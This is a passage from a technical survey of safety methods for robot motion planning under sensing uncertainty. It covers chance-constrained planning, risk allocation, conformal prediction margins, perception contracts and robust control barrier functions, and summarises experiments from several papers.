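Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, trained a network to output both. For a proposed movement of a robot arm and a point in space, it predicts the distance between the point and the whole region that the arm will sweep through, together with a variance. This covers the movement between time steps, which a check at separate steps can miss. The training penalises errors less where the network predicts a large variance, but also penalises large variances, so the network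 does best by reporting a wide spread only where its distances are unreliable. The planner adds the variance of the sensor's error and sets the margin to

α × √(model variance + sensor variance),

where α is the normal quantile. For one of the arms, the network's average standard deviation was 4.4 mm. With a sensor error of 1 cm, the combined figure is 10.9 mm, so the sensor accounts for most of the margin.

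The team had a simulated arm reach a target among 150 randomly placed spheres, and varied the margin and the sensor error. The table gives the results for sensor errors of 0, 1 and 2 cm.

| Margin in standard deviations | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8%, 14%, 20% | 89%, 83%, 78% |
| 1 | 3%, 5%, 9% | 91%, 89%, 81% |
| 2 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 83%, 86%, 69% |

A margin of one standard deviation reduced collisions and raised the success rate. Doubling the margin eliminated collisions, but the arm more often failed to find an acceptable path. When the obstacles moved, the arm still collided in 9% of runs with the larger margin, down from 28% with no margin.

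These results do not guarantee a limit on the probability of failure over the whole movement. Two standard deviations correspond to a limit of 2.3% for one segment of the path, and Chen and colleagues do not divide a joint limit among the segments. In the experiments with fixed obstacles, the planner could also violate the constraint and incur a penalty. The Gaussian assumption is weakest in the tails of the distribution, which a designer would rely on to set a limit as small as 0.1%. Between 0.5% and 0.6% of the network's errors were larger than three predicted standard deviations, about twice the share under a Gaussian.

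*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) keeps the chance constraint but replaces the Gaussian margin with a conformal bound on the gap between the planned and actual paths. Any ordinary planner can then use the approximate model of the robot's motion.

### Failures that overlap

Critics of the method object that Boole's inequality counts overlapping failures more than once. Suppose ten steps each use their full 0.1% share of a 1% limit. If the errors are independent, the true probability of at least one failure is 0.996%, which is close to the limit. If a constant sensor error causes all ten failures together, the true probability is only 0.1%, a tenth of the risk the designer allowed. Ono and colleagues argue that path planning is usually close to the first case, since a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions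 at others. Their failure rates of 0.95% and 0.96% under a 1% limit support this.

Boole's inequality works less well in other applications. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), on running power grids at the lowest cost, finds it clearly over-cautious even with the best allocation of risk. One wrong wind forecast could overload several lines at once, and the inequality counts that event once for each line, however the risk is divided. Ekenberg and colleagues suggest sharper inequalities that allow for some of the overlap. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) computes a policy for the joint constraint directly, without splitting it. In its example, a vehicle moving at constant speed under random disturbances, this gave a better trade-off between cost and safety than a method based on Boole's inequality.

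The looseness hardly affects the robot, because nearly all its risk comes from one step. It would matter in a long corridor with a 2.0 m gap at every step and a sensor whose error persists.

### Brushing past and crashing

Like value at risk, a probability limit does not measure how bad a failure is, so a gap of 0.99 m counts the same as a head-on collision. Setting separate limits for different failures partly addresses this. In a simulated air taxi flight, Ono and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of missing the scenic part of the route but only a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone. Gaussian errors also make large violations rare. When the robot comes too close at the tight step, it is too close by 13 cm on average. Heavier tails could make that figure much worse, and a designer concerned about this can limit the conditional value at risk instead.

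An alternative is to drop the limit and penalize the planner for each collision. Ono and colleagues also tested this, with 100 obstacle positions for each penalty. When the penalty was 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on where the obstacle was, because in some positions driving straight through it scored better than going around. A penalty of 100 still produced risks between 0.9% and 12%.

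This is a good argument for a limit when a regulator or passenger has specified an acceptable risk. It is a weaker argument against penalties in general, because driving through the obstacle, like leaving most COVID-19 cases untreated, suggests only that the penalty was too low. A limit also has a flaw, because the optimiser will accept the full 1% risk of failure to save a trivial amount of fuel.

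### Plans that ignore what the robot will learn

A plan fixed in advance has to allow for all the uncertainty at the start, including uncertainty that later observations will remove. For example, the robot's sensor may become more accurate as the robot nears the obstacle. If the standard deviation at the tight step falls to 0.2 m by the time the robot has to commit, even a 0.1% share needs only 0.62 m of clearance.

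A planner can choose corrections along with the path, as in the sideways drift example, where they cut the spread from 32 cm to 12 cm. Strong corrections can demand more than the motors can deliver, so Ono and colleagues reserve part of the risk for that event. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) chooses the strength of the corrections and the allocation of risk together. Optimising both freely is a difficult, non-convex problem because the margin is the product of a spread, which depends on the corrections, and a quantile, which depends on the risk share. The paper's planner instead selects one correction rule from a precomputed list, and optimises the shares with an approximation of the quantile that standard solvers can handle.

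The robot can also replan after every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. But then limiting each plan's probability of failure to 1% no longer limits the whole passage to 1%. With free risk allocation, each new plan could assign nearly the whole 1% to its first step, and ten such steps could add up to nearly 10%. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour prevent this by allowing every step in every plan at most a tenth of the total, so the ten steps the robot takes stay within the limit. This brings back the equal shares that made the robot reject the passage, although better readings along the way may compensate. Their proof assumes that an acceptable plan exists every time the robot replans. A ground robot can often ensure this by stopping, but an aircraft has to keep a holding pattern or another landing site within reach.

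## Conformal prediction, which sets margins from past errors

For a 1% limit at a single step, the robot's margin was 0.93 m if its errors were Gaussian and 3.98 m if the designer trusted only their mean and variance. Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. Suppose the designer has driven the robot past 99 obstacles, measured the true gap each time, and found that the largest overestimate was 1.3 m.

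### The ranking argument

The score is the estimated gap minus the true gap, so a high score means a dangerous overestimate. If the 99 recorded scores and the next one are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 1% chance of being the largest. A margin of 1.3 m therefore covers the next error with a probability of at least 99%, however inaccurate the sensor is.

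Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With N recorded scores, the next score is no higher than the k-th smallest with probability k/(N + 1), or more if there are ties. For coverage of 1 − ε, the designer sorts the scores and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k comes out larger than N, there are too few records and the only valid margin is infinite. The rule therefore needs at least 9 records for a 10% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

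In split conformal prediction, the designer trains the predictor on one part of the data and computes the scores on the rest, called the calibration set. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new cases, so training errors would not be exchangeable with future ones. Feldman and colleagues instead use full conformal prediction, which holds no data back. They asked people to watch a robot and stop it when it became unsafe, and this can yield as few as 25 failures, which is too few to split.

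With 99 records and a 1% limit, k is 99, so the robot's margin is its largest recorded error, 1.3 m. The tight step has room for only 1.0 m, so the robot refuses the passage. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the largest of 99 would reach 1.3 m only about 6% of the time, but it would exceed 1.0 m 46% of the time. With 99 records, the rule would therefore often block a passage that the Gaussian margin allows. With 999 records, the rule uses the tenth-largest error, which depends much less on any single extreme error.

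A limit of 1% for the whole ten-step passage requires far more data. An equal split gives each step 0.1%, so the designer needs at least 999 recorded passages. Shifting risk to the tight step made the passage feasible under the Gaussian assumption, but here it increases the amount of data needed. If the tight step gets 0.9%, each of the others gets about 0.011%, and certifying a risk that small takes at least 8,999 recorded passages.

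### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that uses these margins to move a robot among people. The planner is a model predictive controller, which replans after every action. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at each future step. The team trained the network on some of the recorded pedestrian paths and measured its errors on the others.

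For each planning time t and each later time τ, the score is the distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. With several pedestrians, it can be the largest of these distances. If the run lasts T steps and δ is the limit on the probability of failure, the team applies the quantile rule with ε = δ/T. The result is a radius C(τ|t), and the planner must satisfy

distance to predicted position at τ ≥ required distance + C(τ|t).

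The team states this for any safety condition whose value changes by at most L per metre of prediction error. The margin is then L times the radius, and L is 1 when the condition is on a distance.

Under the safety theorem, the robot keeps the required distance throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses only the predictions made one step ahead, although the regions for later steps also affect the route. At each step, the robot moves to a point at least the required distance plus C from the pedestrian's predicted position. If the pedestrian ends up within C of that position, the true distance is at least the required one. Each of the T one-step predictions misses by more than C with probability at most δ/T, so by Boole's inequality, the probability of any such miss is at most δ. Like the replanning result of Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, the theorem assumes that an acceptable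 plan exists at every step.

In the main experiment, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The team used 1,000 recorded trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing, and set δ to 5%. The car broke the distance rule in one of the 100 test runs. The one-step regions contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

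These results agree with the theorem, but the experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The run had 60 planning steps, and the team divided δ by only 30 because calibration data was scarce, so the formal guarantee covers half the run. Even with a divisor of 30, the rule picked the second-largest of 1,500 errors. For each prediction distance, the team also used the smallest radius found at any planning time. They let the planner violate the constraint at a penalty because the car did not move exactly as its model predicted.

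### One score for a whole trajectory

Dividing the limit by the number of steps requires a lot of data and widens the regions. In a simpler simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, with 20 steps and a 5% limit, the regions contained the whole trajectory in 498 of 500 tests, or 99.6%.

The robot's designer can instead record one score for each trajectory, its largest error at any step. If that error is within the margin, so are the errors at all the other steps, so applying the ranking argument once covers the whole trajectory. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) gives both this proof and the one that uses Boole's inequality. Errors within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, as long as whole trajectories are exchangeable. To limit the chance of exceeding the margin at any step of the ten-step passage to 1%, the designer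 now needs 99 recorded passages instead of 999.

Predictions usually get worse further ahead, so with a plain maximum the last step tends to determine the score, and the early steps get a much larger margin than they need. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum. If the threshold is C and the weight at step t is αₜ, the margin at that step is C/αₜ. An optimiser chooses the weights that add up to one and make the threshold smallest. It uses a separate batch of trajectories, because weights fitted to the calibration set would make that set's scores look better than future ones.

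With a 5% limit, this method covered 95.6% of simulated pedestrian trajectories on average, compared with 99.5% for the step-by-step method, and its regions were much smaller. For predictions of a fighter jet's altitude, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The improvement was greater for the pedestrians, whose predictions had more very large errors. With 20 steps, the step-by-step method has to cover 99.75% of the errors at each step, so its regions must be large enough to include even those rare errors.

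Weights also let the robot's designer allocate risk among the steps again. The tight step has a third as much room as the others, so the designer can give it three times the weight, which cuts its margin to a third of theirs. The robot may then pass if none of the 99 recorded passages had an overestimate above 1.0 m at the tight step or above 3.0 m anywhere else. A recorded overestimate of 1.3 m blocks the passage only if it happened at the tight step.

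### What the average hides

The 99% in the ranking argument is an average over everything random, including the calibration set. A designer who happens to record 99 small errors gets a margin that is too small and keeps using it. Feldman et al. and Cleaveland et al. both note that the coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution, assuming the scores are independent and have no ties. The table applies this to a 1% limit at a single step.

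| Recorded errors | Error that sets the margin | True failure probability that one designer in 20 exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | Largest | 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th largest | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th largest | 1.2% |

A designer can instead require 95% confidence that the margin from this particular calibration set keeps the failure probability below 1%. That takes at least 299 records, and with exactly 299 the margin is again the largest error in the set.

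The guarantee also holds only on average over future cases. If a tenth of the robot's passages take place in rain, a margin can fail 5.5% of the time in rain and 0.5% in dry weather and still meet a 1% limit overall. Calibrating separately for rain would fix this, but only about ten of the 99 records come from rainy days, and ten records cannot support a limit below 9.1%. No method can calibrate separately for every possible circumstance, because each would need its own records.

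The robot attempts a passage only when the estimated gap is large, which is more likely when the estimate is too high. If it attempts one passage in five, up to 5% of its attempts could fail even though only 1% of all errors exceed the margin. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues addressed this problem by calibrating each action separately.

Wide regions around people, on the other hand, can leave the robot with no acceptable move, which Lindemann and colleagues describe as the robot freezing problem. In CARLA, a planner that had to fix its whole route at the start could not find one. Replanning helps because the regions shrink as the robot gets closer. In the simpler simulation, replanning reduced the average cost, which penalises speed, from 414 to 367.

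*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses freezing by adjusting the confidence level so that a route remains open. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so a route with nine steps at 99.9% and one at 95% is safe with a probability of at least 94.1%. The robot can move, but with a weaker guarantee. The bound also assumes that each step has its stated coverage. The ranking argument supports that assumption only when the level is fixed beforehand, so it does not cover a planner that lowers the level until it finds a route.

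A robot can also freeze because its planner ignores the fact that people usually make way for a robot moving steadily towards them. The planner then finds no path through a crowd that would have let the robot pass, and changing the confidence level can't fix this.

### When the robot changes the errors it calibrated on

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not change how others behave. They argue that this is roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that a robot close to a pedestrian may affect what the pedestrian does. Their experiments could not test the assumption, because the pedestrians' paths came from a stored test set and could not depend on the robot.

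*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The car's plan depends on the margin, the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the plan, and the correct margin depends on the pedestrian's behaviour. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what they will do when the car accelerates. Collecting new records does not solve the problem, because using them changes the margin, which changes the plan and makes those records out of date.

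The problem arises even if nothing in the scene reacts to the robot. Suppose the designer recorded the 99 errors while the robot drove slowly past obstacles, and the resulting margin lets it drive faster. At the higher speed, its camera images blur and its errors grow, so the recorded errors no longer represent the ones it makes. Any agent that acts on a calibrated margin can undermine the calibration in this way, because a change in its policy can change its errors.

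Lindemann and colleagues suggest enlarging the regions to cover every distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. The enlarged regions are valid if the designer knows how far the distribution can move, but that is hard to determine. Later methods correct the margin as errors arrive, calculate the possible shift in advance, or restrict the new policy.

### Correcting the margin as errors arrive

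Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used it to steer a drone around a flying frisbee. Instead of a fixed limit δ, the planner calculates its region at each step with a working limit δₜ, which it updates by the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the region and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ and γ both at 0.01, a miss lowers the working limit by 0.0099 and a hit raises it by 0.0001, so one miss cancels out 99 hits. A lower working limit means a larger region.

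The proof is simple. Once the working limit reaches zero, the region covers everything and another miss is impossible, so the limit can never fall below −γ. Because each miss lowers the limit by a fixed amount, this lower bound caps the number of misses. If the working limit also starts at 0.01, there can be at most 3 misses in the first 100 steps and 12 in the first 1,000. The cap holds however the pedestrians move, even if they are trying to fool the predictor.

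This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A rule that gave an infinite region 99 times in a row and then an empty one would satisfy it. Misses may cluster at the most dangerous moments, and the theorem covers only predictions one step ahead. A robot that meets thousands of pedestrians can benefit from a correct average, but a software agent about to delete a folder cannot make up for a miss in later steps.

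The planner must also be able to act when the prediction region is very large. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) makes this a condition of its safety guarantee. If the region stays above a certain size for long enough, the policy must revert to behaviour whose error rate is below the target. The method also needs continual feedback on whether its predictions were right. A ground robot that can stop and watch usually meets both conditions.

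### Bounding the effect of a new policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for each new policy before the car uses it. In each episode, the car follows one plan for many runs, the designer calculates the radius q that would have covered the pedestrian in those runs, and the planner then prepares the next plan. To correct for the change of plan, they use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which treats the change as a bounded disturbance and enlarges the region by the most that disturbance could add to any score.

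The size of the correction depends on two sensitivities. One limits how far the pedestrian's path can move when the plan changes by a given amount, and the other limits how much the plan changes when the radius changes. Their product, κ, limits how much a change in the radius can affect the pedestrian. If the present radius is r, the next radius r′ is safe when

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2.0 m, the runs show that 1.0 m would have been enough, and κ is 0.25. The next radius is then 1.2 m, which is the observed 1.0 m plus 0.2 m to allow for the pedestrian's response to the 0.8 m change. If the next runs need only 0.9 m, the radius falls to 0.96 m. Each reduction is small enough for the old data to remain informative.

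The theorem guarantees for each episode, with a chosen confidence in the calibration data, that the next plan is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is much stronger than a guarantee about the long-run average, but it requires stronger assumptions. The designer must know a safe starting radius and upper limits on both sensitivities, and the planner must find a feasible plan.

In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, the target was 90% coverage and each episode had 1,000 runs. The predictor was designed to ignore the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The robust method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78. With recalibration each time but no correction, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes, then recovered. A fixed radius of about 0.54, calculated once, covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths.

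A second simulation, of a quadcopter flying among five others, is less informative about safety. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m without a collision, but the uncorrected methods had no collisions either, because the other five had learned to avoid every quadcopter. The designers also set κ to 0.6, which satisfies the safety rule, but their proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third.

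The sensitivity limit is the method's weak point for real pedestrians. In the simulation, people move away smoothly as the car approaches. A real person may cross or wait because of a tiny difference in the car's speed, so a small change in the car's plan can move that person's path by several metres. A valid limit would have to be large enough to allow for that, and the car would then barely be able to reduce its radius.

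The approach suits machines better because their designers know how the machines respond. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies it to teams of robots whose margins affect one another. Errors within a team are strongly dependent, so the method treats a whole mission as one case. If five robots track a target and the user tolerates one failure, the mission's score is the second-largest of the five robots' errors. Five hundred missions give 500 scores, however many robots take part.

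After each batch of missions, the robots exchange messages with their neighbours to calculate the quantile, add an allowance for the effect of the new margins, and choose the smallest margins that satisfy the resulting inequalities. If no margins satisfy them, the robots return to a conservative margin known to be safe. The guarantee applies to the calibration data actually collected, with a stated confidence. With 500 missions, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the robots use about the 462nd-smallest score, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 451st.

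In one simulation, six drones of two types carried a load together, and the margins allowed for errors in the force each drone applied. From the drones' equations, Cherenson and Panagou calculated that changing the margins by 1 newton could raise a mission's score by at most 0.106 newtons for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. They then simulated pairs of missions with identical disturbances and different margins, and every change in score stayed below these limits. Designers can't run this check on real pedestrians, because nobody can replay the same encounter with a different car.

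### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a sensitivity limit by restricting the new policy. An agent knows how often each policy would choose an action, even though it does not know how the world will respond. With records from a safe policy, it can estimate the risk of another policy by giving more weight to the recorded actions that the other policy would take more often.

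Suppose the robot's safe policy passes close to obstacles 10% of the time and takes a wide detour otherwise. Close passes fail 4% of the time and detours 0.2%, so its overall risk is 0.58%. A new policy, trained for speed, would pass close 80% of the time, and its overall risk would be 3.2%, above the limit of 1%.

The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.5, the close pass is capped at 0.05 and the detour stays at 0.20. After rescaling, the robot passes close a fifth of the time, at a risk of 0.96%. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

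In practice the agent must estimate these risks from limited records, and choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the records happen to understate. The method therefore starts from the safest cap and raises it step by step. At each step it includes an imaginary new case with the worst possible loss in the weighted average, and it stops before that average exceeds the limit. The theorem guarantees that the chosen policy's expected loss is below the limit plus a small term, which depends on how much replacing one record could change the cap.

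Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic version of a molecular design task, in which a small language model proposes sequences. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept that share near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60% the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Limits that loose would be useless for a robot near people, but the method also kept to a 20% limit in a second set of experiments, on selecting training data. The exact weights required too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

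The guarantee is again an average over situations and calibration data. Prinster and colleagues recommend it for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but caution that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe now. It also assumes that the situations themselves keep occurring with the same frequencies, so it suits separate decisions, such as which sequence to test, better than a drive through a crowd, where each move changes the next situation. The records contain no evidence about actions that the safe policy never takes. If the robot has always made the detour, no weighting of its past passages can show what would happen if it passed close.

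## Perception contracts, which bound sensing error by situation

Conformal prediction sets margins from pooled errors, so a robot that drives mostly in dry weather can get a margin that fails too often in rain. A perception contract instead lists, for each true state, the outputs that a perception module may produce. Engineers test the module against this list and use the list in place of the module when proving that the whole system is safe.

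Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the definition. Let M(x) be the set of readings allowed in state x. For a given range of states and environmental conditions, M is a perception contract if it meets two requirements:

- Conformance: in every state and condition in the range, the module's output is in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives any outputs in M(x), however unfavourable.

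Suppose the robot's distance sensor has an error, in clear weather, of at most 0.1 m plus 20% of the true gap. At a true gap d, the contract allows readings from 0.8d − 0.1 to 1.2d + 0.1. Suppose also that the robot proceeds only if the reading is at least 1.3 m. When the true gap is below the required 1.0 m, every allowed reading is below 1.3 m, so the robot stops. This proof of correctness needs only the contract's bounds, not knowledge of how the sensor works. An engineer can check that the sensor conforms to the contract by placing it at known distances and comparing its readings with the bounds.

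The contract turns the safety requirement on the whole robot into a requirement on the sensor alone. Neural networks that interpret images usually lack such a specification, so testers cannot tell which errors matter. The contract must allow enough error for a real sensor to conform, but not so much that the safety proof fails. The robot's earlier sensor, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.4 m, would break this contract on about a fifth of its readings at a true gap of 2.0 m.

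For a system that moves over many steps, the proof compares the real system with an imaginary one in which the contract replaces the module. Both start in the same state. Because the module conforms to the contract, its first reading is one the contract allows, so the imaginary system could also reach the real system's next state. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The real system therefore never reaches an unsafe state if the imaginary one cannot.

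The module must conform wherever the real system goes, but the proof is supposed to establish where that is. Li and colleagues avoid this apparent circularity by requiring conformance over a deliberately oversized region and then proving that the system stays in a much smaller one.

### Learning and refining a contract

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) concerns a car that stays in its lane using a network that finds the markings in camera images. Li and colleagues extended the approach to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, descending at 3 degrees from 2.3 km away. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The team varied the ambient light and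 the sun's angle.

To learn a contract, they sample states and lighting conditions, run the perception module on each, and fit two functions. One gives the typical output in each state. The other gives a radius around it, large enough to contain a chosen share of the sampled outputs. A standard inequality gives the number of samples needed to be confident, at level 1 − δ, that the true share is no more than ε below the share in the sample:

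n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, n is about 34,500, and the team used 40,000. The formula strictly applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but the team fitted theirs to the same samples. This probably makes little difference with so many samples.

A contract learned over all lighting conditions may be too loose to prove safety, so their algorithm refines it. The algorithm calculates every position the aircraft could reach if its readings fell anywhere within the contract. If some of these positions are outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops lighting conditions in which the readings are far from the truth, and learns a new contract. It stops when all reachable positions are inside the boxes. If at some moment they are all outside, it reports a counterexample.

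For the landing aircraft, the algorithm needed 12 rounds. It removed many conditions in which the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1.0 was normal. It also removed a region with near-normal light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, where glare kept the network from detecting the runway points. In dimmer light, between 0.4 and 0.6, a sun at the same angle helped, and the module worked reliably. Tests that varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this interaction between light and sun angle.

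The second study used a simulated drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light. The drone's perception software combines each image with earlier ones and is very sensitive to conditions, so the team set a lower target for conformance.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance in the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
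| Conformance in new runs, accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe runs, accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs, rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contracts separated good conditions from bad ones well. The algorithm also found a real counterexample when the team widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m above the ground. All 30 simulated landings from the starting positions and conditions it identified were unsafe.

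The safety proof requires every reading to conform to the contract, but 410 of the 30,000 readings in the 30 new landings did not, an average of about 14 per landing. One aircraft left the region that it should never leave under the proof, although it stayed inside the boxes. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because the proof allows for the worst permitted reading at every step, which is much harsher than an occasional bad reading. The simulations are therefore good evidence that these landings are safe, but the proof alone does not establish it.

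### From a reading back to the true state

A contract gives the possible readings for each true state. During operation, the robot has a reading and needs to infer the state, so it can collect all the states in which the contract allows that reading. This set, called the preimage of the reading, always contains the true state if the sensor conforms to the contract.

For a reading r, the robot's true gap is between (r − 0.1)/1.2 and (r + 0.1)/0.8. A reading of 2.0 m implies a true gap between 1.58 m and 2.63 m. Even the smallest possible gap exceeds 1.0 m, so the robot proceeds. The range is lopsided because the permitted error depends on the true gap. A designer who calculated the 20% from the reading instead would get a range of 1.5 m to 2.5 m, and would wrongly rule out gaps between 2.5 m and 2.63 m.

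In fog, this contract sets no bound, so a reading of 2.0 m is compatible with any gap. The robot needs a fallback, such as stopping or switching to a sensor that works in fog. It also has to recognise fog, which is itself a perception problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors that check learned perception during operation for similar reasons. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) uses a similar fallback for software, where a fixed rule denies permission if a required fact is unknown.

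Sometimes a better fallback is to look again. Sun, Yang and Mitra tested this on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a small pad (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, 2023). They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of estimated and true pad positions. The network takes the quadcopter's state and its latest estimate of the pad's position, and outputs an ellipsoid meant to contain the true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are needlessly large.

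If the ellipsoid fits inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies only as far as the near surface of the ellipsoid, to avoid hitting the pad, and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while a version that treated its first estimate as almost exact missed the target in 9 of 10. The method does not guarantee that a new measurement will be more accurate, so in principle the quadcopter could keep measuring and never land.

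### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A preimage may contain both safe and dangerous states, and most existing controllers accept only one state as input. Miao and colleagues choose the riskiest state in the set and have the controller act as if it were the actual state. The robot would therefore treat a reading of 2.0 m as a gap of 1.58 m.

They prove that the corrected system stays safe if the perception module conforms and the measure of risk ranks states so that any action that keeps one state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. This condition usually holds for braking, because braking hard enough for a car 10 m ahead is also enough for one 20 m ahead. It may not hold for steering, because if a car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the edge it is more likely to be near takes it towards the other.

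The team tested the method in simulation on a cruise control system that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception software, it was safe in the 9 clear-weather scenarios but crashed or left its lane in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe.

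The corrected car took only 2.8% longer on average than a car with perfect perception, but this average covers just the scenarios that the corrected car finished safely.

Miao and colleagues built the preimage by training a network on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states. For each reading, the network produces a sample of possible states. In new test cases, this set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. According to the logs, the true state was outside the set in the 12 remaining failures, so the theorem did not apply. The results for each controller suggest that this does not fully explain the failures.

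| Steering method | Unsafe before correction | Unsafe after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 0 |

All three controllers faced the same roads and weather. The last controller may have kept the car out of states where the contract was wrong, or it may have handled the errors better. Either way, a conformance figure for the perception module does not by itself predict how often the whole system will fail.

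### Putting the error bound into the controller

A designer can also write the error bound into the rule that limits the controller's actions. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, do this with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

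rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero at the boundary and grows with h. The system can approach the boundary quickly from far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer and can never cross it.

Suppose the robot sets its approach speed directly, and let h be the gap minus 1.0 m and α(h) be 0.5h per second. At a known gap of 2.0 m, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. If 2.0 m is only a reading, the robot must satisfy the rule for every gap in the preimage. The smallest is 1.58 m, which lowers the speed limit to 0.29 m/s.

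Checking every possible state is difficult for a more complicated system. Dean and colleagues therefore apply the rule to the estimated state and subtract a penalty from its left side:

ε × (a + b × size of the action).

Here ε is the largest possible error, and a and b limit how quickly the terms of the rule change between states. The robot's motor has the same effect at every gap, so b is zero, and a is 0.5. The true gap could be 0.63 m larger than the reading, so ε is 0.63 m and the speed limit falls to 0.19 m/s. This is lower than necessary because the penalty treats underestimating the gap as just as dangerous as overestimating it. But the penalty lets a standard optimiser find the permitted action closest to the original controller's choice.

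The same formula gives the largest error the controller can tolerate in each state, which engineers can use as a specification for the perception module. Dean and colleagues also calculate how many training examples are needed near each state, so engineers can collect more data where the tolerance is small. This calculation relies on a simplified model of how errors shrink with more data. They point out that machine learning research usually studies average errors, while this guarantee needs a bound on the error at every point.

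In simulation, a model trained on 800 images estimated a Segway's position and tilt. The ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave its safe region, but the robust one, designed for errors up to 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly over that bound, so the guarantee did not strictly cover the run. A follow-up, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), reports experiments that support the method.

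Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, object that a designer may not know the error bound, and that the method guarantees nothing if the error exceeds it. A system with an ordinary barrier function may also lack a measurement-robust one. Their alternative adds a safety term that does not depend on the size of the error. While the error is small, the system stays in the original safe region. For larger errors, up to a second threshold, it stays in a somewhat larger region. In one example, where the system started just outside the safe region, a large enough error made the state grow without limit under the earlier method, but the new method kept it bounded.

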